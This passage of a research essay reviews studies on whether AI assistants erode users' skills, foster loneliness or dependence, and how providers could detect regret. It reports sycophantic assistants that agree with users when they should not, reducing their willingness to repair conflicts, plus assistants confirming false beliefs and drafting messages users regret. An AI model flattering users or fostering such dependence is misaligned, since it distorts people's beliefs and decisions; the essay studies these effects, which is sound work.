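Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, but the control group had just had more practice, and the AI group had become used to quick answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI finishes a problem in seconds, people's sense of how long a problem should take shifts, and working alone then feels harder. This differs from the effect in Fudenberg and Levine's model, where AI makes unaided work harder only while it is available. The shift Liu and colleagues describe could explain part of Mara's two hours in front of the empty page, and if so, she might have been much quicker after a few days without the assistant. We can't tell from the experiments, because the researchers tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

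### Failing to learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete and correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

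The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, but imprecise, because each group had only 26 people. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the control group, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four people in the control group did not.

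The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median participant in the control group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the control group's errors came from misusing Trio, so fixing them required some understanding of how it works. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from working through these errors.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

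| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
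| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only conceptual questions learned about as much as the control group and saved about three minutes. Those who handed over everything saved more time and learned much less. Spending longer did not help by itself, since the slowest group had the lowest scores. The groups are tiny and participants chose their own methods, so the exact ranking means little. Still, the two people at the top of the table began with the same request as those who delegated everything and differed in what they asked next, so no one could have told them apart from the first request alone.

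It is hard to keep people from using AI during an experiment. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help. If many ignored this request, their results could be off in either direction, depending on which group cheated more.

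*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a much larger trial, which compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes in three year groups had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the term's material (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

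*When the Scaffold Stays On*, a literature review by Yao (2026), includes the results of a study by Bastani and colleagues. Students with GPT Base got practice grades 48% higher than the control group's, but 17% lower grades on an exam without AI. A student who would otherwise have scored 60 would have scored about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor also raised practice grades, without the same loss on the exam.

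This is better evidence than the two other studies, which sorted people by method, because here the researchers decided which version each student got. It shows that the way an assistant answers can change what people learn. But Bastani and colleagues claim only that the tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm, not that the tutor taught more than a textbook did. The teachers in their study also knew in advance which topics the students would practise, whereas an assistant that receives Mara's request has no lesson plan to work from.

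Caosun and Aral cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which students who studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less of the material 45 days later than those who studied without it.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports no measured loss of skill among beginners from after-school coding camps in Canada who learned programming with an early AI code generator. They worked faster and better with the generator and were less frustrated. They did no worse than other learners when modifying code by hand, or when they later worked without the generator. One possible reason is that the study included modifying code by hand, so the generator could not take over all of the practice. The generator may also have helped beginners who would otherwise have got stuck to practise more.

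### Losing a skill one already had

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) follows the first year of an AI system for planning radiation treatment at a five-site North American hospital group. The system, a specialised commercial product and not a chatbot, proposes doses that staff review and adjust. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, who draw up the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

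With the AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a senior oncologist told the researchers "My intuition is rusting", because he no longer sensed problems in complex plans as readily. A dosimetrist who used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

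These reports come from experts describing their own work, so they fit Mara's case better than any quiz on an unfamiliar library, but they are weak measurements. The study had no comparison group, and its main check on unaided work was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to. Midway through the year, the researchers added a feature to counter overreliance that let staff see who had made earlier decisions and why, so the results do not describe a year of ordinary use. Stopping at two candidate plans may also simply be sensible if the AI's first plan is good.

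In an observational study at several centres, which Yao summarises, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced AI assistance. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or sixty fewer per thousand colonoscopies.

This is the strongest evidence here that people can get worse at something they could already do, but it has two weaknesses. First, nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. Second, even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. A doctor used to having a computer point out suspicious spots may look less carefully when it is off. That would be closer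 to what Liu and colleagues found with fractions, and it might wear off quickly. Missed adenomas harm patients either way, but how long the doctors would need to recover depends on the cause.

### When unaided skill survived or improved

Some people get better at working without AI after using it. The study closest to Mara's job is Autor and colleagues' (2026) three-month randomised experiment with practising patent lawyers, which Yao also summarises. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it outperformed their control group. The junior lawyers did no better on average than theirs, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

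Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied call-centre workers whose AI assistant sometimes went down, which provided a natural test much like Mara's bad morning. According to Yao, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during those outages than they had before they first got it. Some of that gain may come from more time in the job, and speed is not the same as quality, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large loss of skill.

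In chess, where the record is longer, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the gain among weaker players. Yao points out that the computer replaces the opponent, so the player still does all the thinking. The assistant that drafted Mara's reports did her part of the work instead.

In other studies, the benefit disappeared once people no longer had the tool. Shen and Tamkin cite Wu and colleagues, who found that people wrote better with AI but no better afterwards, and Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants kept their new technical abilities only while they had access to AI. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton". People who take one off are as strong as they were before, which is a better outcome than Mara's.

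### From one session to a year

Multiplying the effect of one session by fifty is not a sound way to estimate the effect of fifty reports. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect grows or fades with daily use. None of the randomised trials above lasted more than about three months, and the three-month trial found no average loss.

A year of real use may do less damage than the short experiments suggest, because participants had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid people a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, and none of those people would need Trio the following week. Someone whose job depends on a skill has more reason to protect it.

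There are also reasons to expect more damage. Shen and Tamkin regard their result as a lower bound, because their participants had to read the code and compose questions, whereas coding agents need much less from the user. People working to a real deadline may also have less time to be curious than participants in a one-hour experiment. And if Liu and colleagues are right about why people gave up, the effect could compound, with each delegated task making the next unaided one feel longer.

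Yao's own observational study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, and so looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick debugging retries. After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed these traces more strongly (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. The difference is modest, and it reflects how fast people improved, not whether they lost skill.

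Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. One of these was the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Among teams there that had started in the AI era, those whose members had recently shifted further towards the AI-like pattern scored somewhat higher, though the result fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to help them practise rather than to do the practice for them. This is plausible, but programmers who are simply improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, and the shift in practice did not clearly coincide with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

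Together, the studies do not support the assumption that AI use always causes a net loss of skill. Whether people kept practising seems to matter more than how long they had the tool. Mara still checked and corrected every draft, so she kept practising those skills, but she stopped practising how to decide what a report should say. I expect a year of that to make her slower at starting a report, though none of these studies measured it.

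AI researchers may be slow to produce more evidence. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them on deskilling. Most of the studies above come from economics, medicine, education and research on how people use computers.

### Did they notice?

If Mara had felt her skill slipping in March, she could have taken that into account in her next request. The evidence on whether people notice is mixed. In the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, the AI group rated their own learning lower than the control group rated theirs. Some said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. But they said so after taking the quiz, and may have noticed only because of it.

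Other programmers doubted their skills without being tested on them. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) summarises an unfinished laboratory experiment in which students who programmed with ChatGPT felt more confident and found the tasks less complex, but were less confident that they could later apply the skills on their own. Developers in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) liked how quickly they could learn with AI but worried about gaps in their knowledge and about relying on AI too much. General worries like these don't show which skill is fading or how fast.

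Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, conclude from a review of the literature that people who rely on AI to cover a gap in their skills can develop a false sense of competence. Yao cites experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported higher confidence even after the AI had made mistakes.

In the first months, a few of the cancer specialists felt that their instincts had dulled, but they found this hard to describe, and every figure the hospital tracked was improving. Their concerns became concrete only after about six months. When staff discussed the problem in a workshop, they recalled near-misses that they had not connected with a loss of skill until then. Mara works alone with her assistant and had no such discussion.

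A few of the staff found ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before running the AI, and the closest guess won a coffee. Ehsan and colleagues describe these habits as a way of staying sharp, but the habits also let the staff regularly measure what they could still do.

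## Does repeated use make people lonelier, more attached or unable to stop?

Mara can test how the year affected her writing by drafting a report alone, but she has no similar test for its effect on her friendships. She saw her friends less and talked to the assistant more. The assistant may have taken their place, or she may have turned to it because they had moved away. To separate such explanations, researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots for up to four weeks and asked how lonely, attached or satisfied they felt. These trials give fairly good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it within a month. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier is much weaker, and none of the trials could show that anyone had become unable to stop using them.

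### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and also to one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

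Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot (distress at separation and a feeling of needing it), and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences).

The assigned conditions made little difference. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those assigned either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. No regression coefficient for these differences was larger than 0.11, on scales of four or five points.

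Time spent with the chatbot was more consistently linked to worse outcomes. People who talked to it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, depended on it more and reported more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so these are correlations. If a participant's sister stopped speaking to her in the second week, she might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for that. Some participants' dependence also seems to have begun before the trial, since those who had already used companion chatbots were more dependent at the end.

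A less obvious flaw in the comparison between voice and text is that it adjusts for how long people used the chatbot. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If longer use does harm, comparing only people who spent equal time leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking. The adjustment also undoes some of the randomisation, because someone who spent only four minutes a day with the engaging voice was probably less drawn to the chatbot than someone who typed for four minutes. Some of the apparent benefit of voice could come from this adjustment.

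Few participants used the chatbot as Mara did. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause of either change.

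One correlation is more relevant to Mara's reports than to her evenings. Among people who talked for longer, those given non-personal topics became more emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving without confiding in it, though they did not test this.

### Liking it less, missing it more

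Psychologists distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a mild form of this pattern in the general population.

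To vary a chatbot's warmth and little else, Kirk and colleagues used a *steering vector*, a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract in chosen amounts to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait here was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of being invested in the user. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and came back a month later.

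In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. To measure wanting, the researchers asked each week how sad people felt when their conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones, even as people felt less understood by the AI.

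The warm versions also increased people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. A single conversation had no significant effect on this interest a month later. The increase is among the most direct experimental evidence that using AI can change what people want afterwards.

The rise in sadness is harder to interpret. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Feeling sad when a month-long daily routine ends does not necessarily mean someone is developing a craving, just as people can be sorry to leave an evening class they had stopped enjoying.

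Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed:

| | Wanted the AI more | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. That figure is not a rate of dependence, because a small change in each rating was enough to put someone in this group, and the final week made many people sadder. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. The share of people in this group was roughly 4 percentage points higher with a warm version than with a cold one, or about one extra person for every 23. When a warm version was combined with emotional topics, the difference was about 9 points, or one extra person for every 11.

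Memory made the AI seem a little more like a friend, but it did not change how much people liked it or how healthy they were at the end. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, reached a similar conclusion from a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them from a survey, or one that had no information about them. How close they felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on any personal information. However, the trial did not randomise repetition, because everyone used a chatbot every day, so some of the change over the week could come from people getting used to the study.

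### When the assistant always agrees

Mara's assistant was honest with her, but real assistants often agree with users when they should not, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied its effects on people in conflict with someone else in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), published in *Science* in 2026. People who had discussed the conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to try to repair it than people who had used a non-sycophantic version. This may be because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. Yet people trusted the sycophantic AI more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. Willingness to use an AI again may be a first step towards dependence, but it is much less serious than Mara's two hours in front of an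 empty page.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tracked such effects for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

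By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs repeating.

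People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, and the sycophantic AI did not significantly change how well they felt other people understood them. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by their AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an AI that understands people effortlessly raises the standard people hold their friends to. In a separate experiment, people who had just had one conversation with a sycophantic AI expected that getting a friend or relative to understand the same problem would take more effort.

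This could be an early stage of what happened to Mara, who did withdraw, or it could be where the process usually stops. The preference for asking the AI appeared early in the three weeks and then persisted, whereas we would expect a gradual increase if each conversation added a little more. Participants did feel more understood by the AI from session to session, although the chatbot remembered nothing between them.

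The lower satisfaction comes from comparing two kinds of chatbot, so it does not show that the neutral one did any harm. An honest assistant like Mara's is closer to the neutral one. Kirk and colleagues' trial is the better guide to her evenings because it varied warmth, and an assistant can be warm without flattering anyone.

Users given a choice may not avoid sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

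### Relief tonight, loneliness next month

De Freitas and colleagues (2026), by contrast, find that AI companions reduce loneliness, and Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which even short use did so. Denton and colleagues report in a literature review that companions can reduce chronic loneliness and improve long-term wellbeing among people who already have a moderate social network. People can also rehearse a difficult conversation with an AI and go into the real one more confident. If Mara had spent her evenings practising what to say to her sister, the two might have grown closer.

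These findings can be true even if long use makes some people lonelier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara's loneliness is at first 4 out of 10 before she opens the assistant and 3 afterwards, but each evening with it replaces some contact with friends and leaves her 0.05 points lonelier from then on. After 40 evenings, she starts at 6 and ends at 5. A researcher who only compared her loneliness just before and just after each conversation would record a one-point improvement every time, even though she is now lonelier after talking to the assistant than she used to be beforehand.

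The result also depends on what people would otherwise have done. An evening with the assistant may be better than an evening alone but worse than one with a friend, so the same product could help someone who has nobody to call and harm someone who would have gone out.

To detect both the relief and the harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to have access to the assistant or no access for several months. They would ask everyone about loneliness at a fixed time, such as Sunday morning, and ask those with access again before and after conversations. On randomly chosen evenings, they would also block the assistant for people with access. If those people felt worse on the blocked evenings but were lonelier on Sundays than the comparison group, the relief and the harm would both be real. A follow-up after access ended would show whether the harm lasted. The comparison group would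 be hard to maintain, given how many programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI after being told not to.

Kirk and colleagues came closest to this design, because they measured mood around each conversation and health over the month. Warm versions improved mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but this benefit shrank with repeated use. After four weeks, people who had used warm versions did not differ from those who had used cold ones in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The trial therefore found no lasting benefit or harm from warmth.

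People who had discussed emotional matters with the AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than the people in the other trial who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the people who discussed emotional matters missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, but note that they did not assign people to the two trials at random.

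Advice also produced no lasting gain in wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, so the effect of seeking advice on a problem was about 16 percentage points. The advice temporarily lowered people's wellbeing, which later was no better or worse than the hobby group's. People who got advice from an AI that had personal information about them followed it slightly more often and reported higher wellbeing than those whose AI had none.

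Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this result among their evidence that AI assistants are not serving people well in such matters, which reads too much into it. A 20-minute conversation with a friend would rarely change anyone's wellbeing three weeks later either, and the control group had a pleasant chat with the same AI. The trial does show that people act on an assistant's advice, even about serious problems. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

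### Can a questionnaire show that someone cannot stop?

Compulsive use is the least studied of these outcomes. When Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the leading AI conferences, they found only two papers on addiction. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists several questionnaires that researchers have developed about chatbot use, including scales for compulsive or excessive use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioural dependency.

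If people are randomly assigned to different chatbot designs and one group scores higher on the same questions, the design probably made some difference, even if it is unclear what a score of 3 means. Repeated answers can also show whether a person is changing. But a high score does not show that someone has lost control, because a person can use an assistant for hours a day, miss it when it is down, and be entirely happy with that. A low score is also weak evidence that someone is not dependent, since the users in Milton and colleagues' study who described themselves as dependent did not, on average, score as dependent.

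Researchers could measure compulsive use like Mara's quite directly by asking people on Sunday how many evenings they wanted to spend with the assistant in the coming week, then counting how many they did. Mara's broken October resolution would show up as a gap between the two numbers, while a contented heavy user would have no gap. Some people would behave better than usual because they knew someone was counting, a problem Mitchell and colleagues point out in trials of this kind generally.

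The trials above could not have shown such a gap, because the researchers decided when people talked to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues scheduled one conversation each weekday. Fang and colleagues let participants continue beyond five minutes, and some did, but nobody recorded how long they had meant to talk. We also can't tell whether a participant who felt sad when the conversation ended would have used the chatbot every night if allowed to, or forgotten about it within days.

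### Who took part, and which models they used

Unlike Mara, participants in these trials opened the chatbot because researchers had asked them to and, in most cases, were paying them. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, paid an extra $10 to anyone who completed all 12 sessions. Few of these conversations were therefore endorsed requests like Mara's. Payment keeps people in the trial who would otherwise have lost interest, which probably makes the average effect smaller than it would be among people who seek out a chatbot. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support, but only 4% did so daily.

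Dropout was modest. In Kirk and colleagues' two trials, 89% and 87% of people finished, and about 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' participants returned for the second of two sessions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 84% of people in the AI groups completed every session, while 90% of those without AI completed both of their surveys. Because the effects are so small, even this much dropout could bias the results in either direction. People may leave because the chatbot upsets them, or because they are seeing friends again and have no time for it. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a day, so their results describe only people who came back five days in a row.

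These studies used old models. Fang, Ibrahim, Luettgau and their colleagues all used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, both first released in 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments as late as spring 2026, but with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may be better at conversation, and may also be better at noticing when a user would benefit more from calling someone.

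Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. On their other scale, where 0 is the unmodified Llama model and 1 is the warmest version, the median model from 2025 stood at about 0.28. In their trial, people became most attached at around 0.5, and the warmest version put them off. If developers have continued in the same direction, current assistants are closer to the level at which attachment was strongest.

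## Do users in fact regret it, and would anyone see it?

People can lose a skill or drift away from friends without minding, so evidence of such changes does not show that users regret them. Mara regrets her year, but she says so to a colleague in December, so the company that runs her assistant would probably not find out, even though it has the text of all her conversations with the assistant.

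Sharma and colleagues were the first to search for this kind of harm in real conversations on a large scale. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two models processed the conversations, and no researcher read them. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with nothing relevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales.

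*Reality distortion potential* is the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. It is severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong. *Action distortion potential* arises when she hands over decisions or words that ought to express her own values, such as a message ending a relationship. These ratings describe what a conversation could lead to. Where Opus found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which the paper calls *actualised* disempowerment. One such sign is a user saying she regrets a message she sent.

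| | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last figure comes to about 270 conversations in the week. Many were with users who regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted. The people with actualised reality distortion mostly kept the beliefs they had formed. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

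These are rates per conversation, and the rate per user could be much higher. If every user had 200 conversations a year and the cases were spread evenly, about 3.5% of users would have at least one conversation with actualised action distortion. The share would be far lower if a few people had most of the cases.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualised harm are probably too low, because many people never tell the assistant what happened next. But such harm is so rare that if Opus wrongly flagged just one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.018%. The researchers checked its ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the correct rating was "severe".

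### Liked at the time

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held across all the domains they compared, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because people rate a sympathetic listener more kindly than faulty code.

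Users gave well below average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own. This result partly follows from the method, because regret was one of the signs Opus looked for, and someone who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs up. More tellingly, conversations with actualised reality distortion still scored above average. Those users had apparently come to believe something false and were pleased with the conversation that led them to it.

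The ratings show that a thumbs up is poor evidence that a user will be content later. But none of this shows that people prefer to be disempowered, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues do allow that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

They then tested a *preference model*, which is trained on people's ratings of answers and used to reward an AI during training. Opus wrote 3,600 conversations in which an assistant might be led to give a disempowering answer, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus marked the disempowering ones. The researchers then drew some of the answers at random and kept the one the preference model scored highest. As they drew more answers, the share of disempowering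 ones among those kept would rise if the preference model favoured them and fall if it penalised them.

The share of disempowering answers barely changed. This preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not favour disempowering ones the way users' ratings did, but it did not reduce them either. The prompts were artificial, and Opus sometimes marked near-identical answers differently, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

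In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or people who once complained about bad code may have had less to complain about and stopped leaving ratings.

### Mara's transcripts, one at a time

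The study would almost certainly have missed Mara. Her request for a draft on Thursday is ordinary help with her job, and the scheme rates low-stakes or technical help as "none". Her evenings would probably count as "mild" attachment, which covers pleasant routines in people whose self-worth does not depend on the assistant. Opus might have rated a conversation as moderate dependence if she had told the assistant about her two hours in front of the empty page, but she told a colleague instead.

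Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a person across conversations. This matters more for regret about a whole year of use than for regret about one message. Someone who sent a disastrous text can complain in the chat where she got it, but someone who regrets having the AI write fifty good reports has no obvious conversation in which to say so.

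The study did find some people who sound like Mara in October. About 1 conversation in 390 showed moderate or severe reliance on the assistant. In the summaries of these conversations, compulsive use was common, and some users kept coming back after saying they meant to manage alone. The study could identify these users because they told the assistant what they intended. If Mara never mentioned her intentions, her provider could count the evenings she spent with the assistant but could not tell how many she had meant to spend elsewhere.

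### What people do when offered a lock

Economists have found a way to detect unwanted use of social media without relying on complaints. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) treats addiction as a combination of *habit formation*, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and a *self-control problem*, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur alone. For example, playing the piano can be habit-forming for someone who is glad to have the habit.

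About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. To test for habit formation, Allcott and colleagues offered a random quarter of them $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, it still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, its use should have returned to normal when the payments stopped.

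To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app, without paying them to do so. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately. A person who always does what she planned has no use for such a limit, but 78% of this group set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end of the experiment. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

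Habit makes the self-control problem worse, because each extra minute today leads to more use later. In the bonus group, a cut of one minute led to a further cut of about a third of a minute in the next three weeks and a fifth of a minute in the three weeks after that. If the effect kept fading at that rate, a lasting cut of 22 minutes would eventually grow to about 42. Using their full model, Allcott and colleagues estimate the eventual cut at 48 minutes and conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of use.

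Participants understood their habits but mostly didn't act on that understanding. They predicted quite accurately how much less they would use the apps after the bonus ended. The bonus group also knew three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, but they hardly cut down in preparation, even though this would have made the paid weeks easier. Their early response was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. Mara, too, could know that using the assistant tonight makes her more likely to use it tomorrow, and still open it.

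Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment in the first months of the pandemic, with volunteers who were not representative of Americans. They also asked people in surveys how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set limits to match, so adding a limit button to an app would probably do less on its own. Still, people with limits reported fewer signs of addiction and a closer match between their ideal and actual use, which suggests that most of them welcomed the result.

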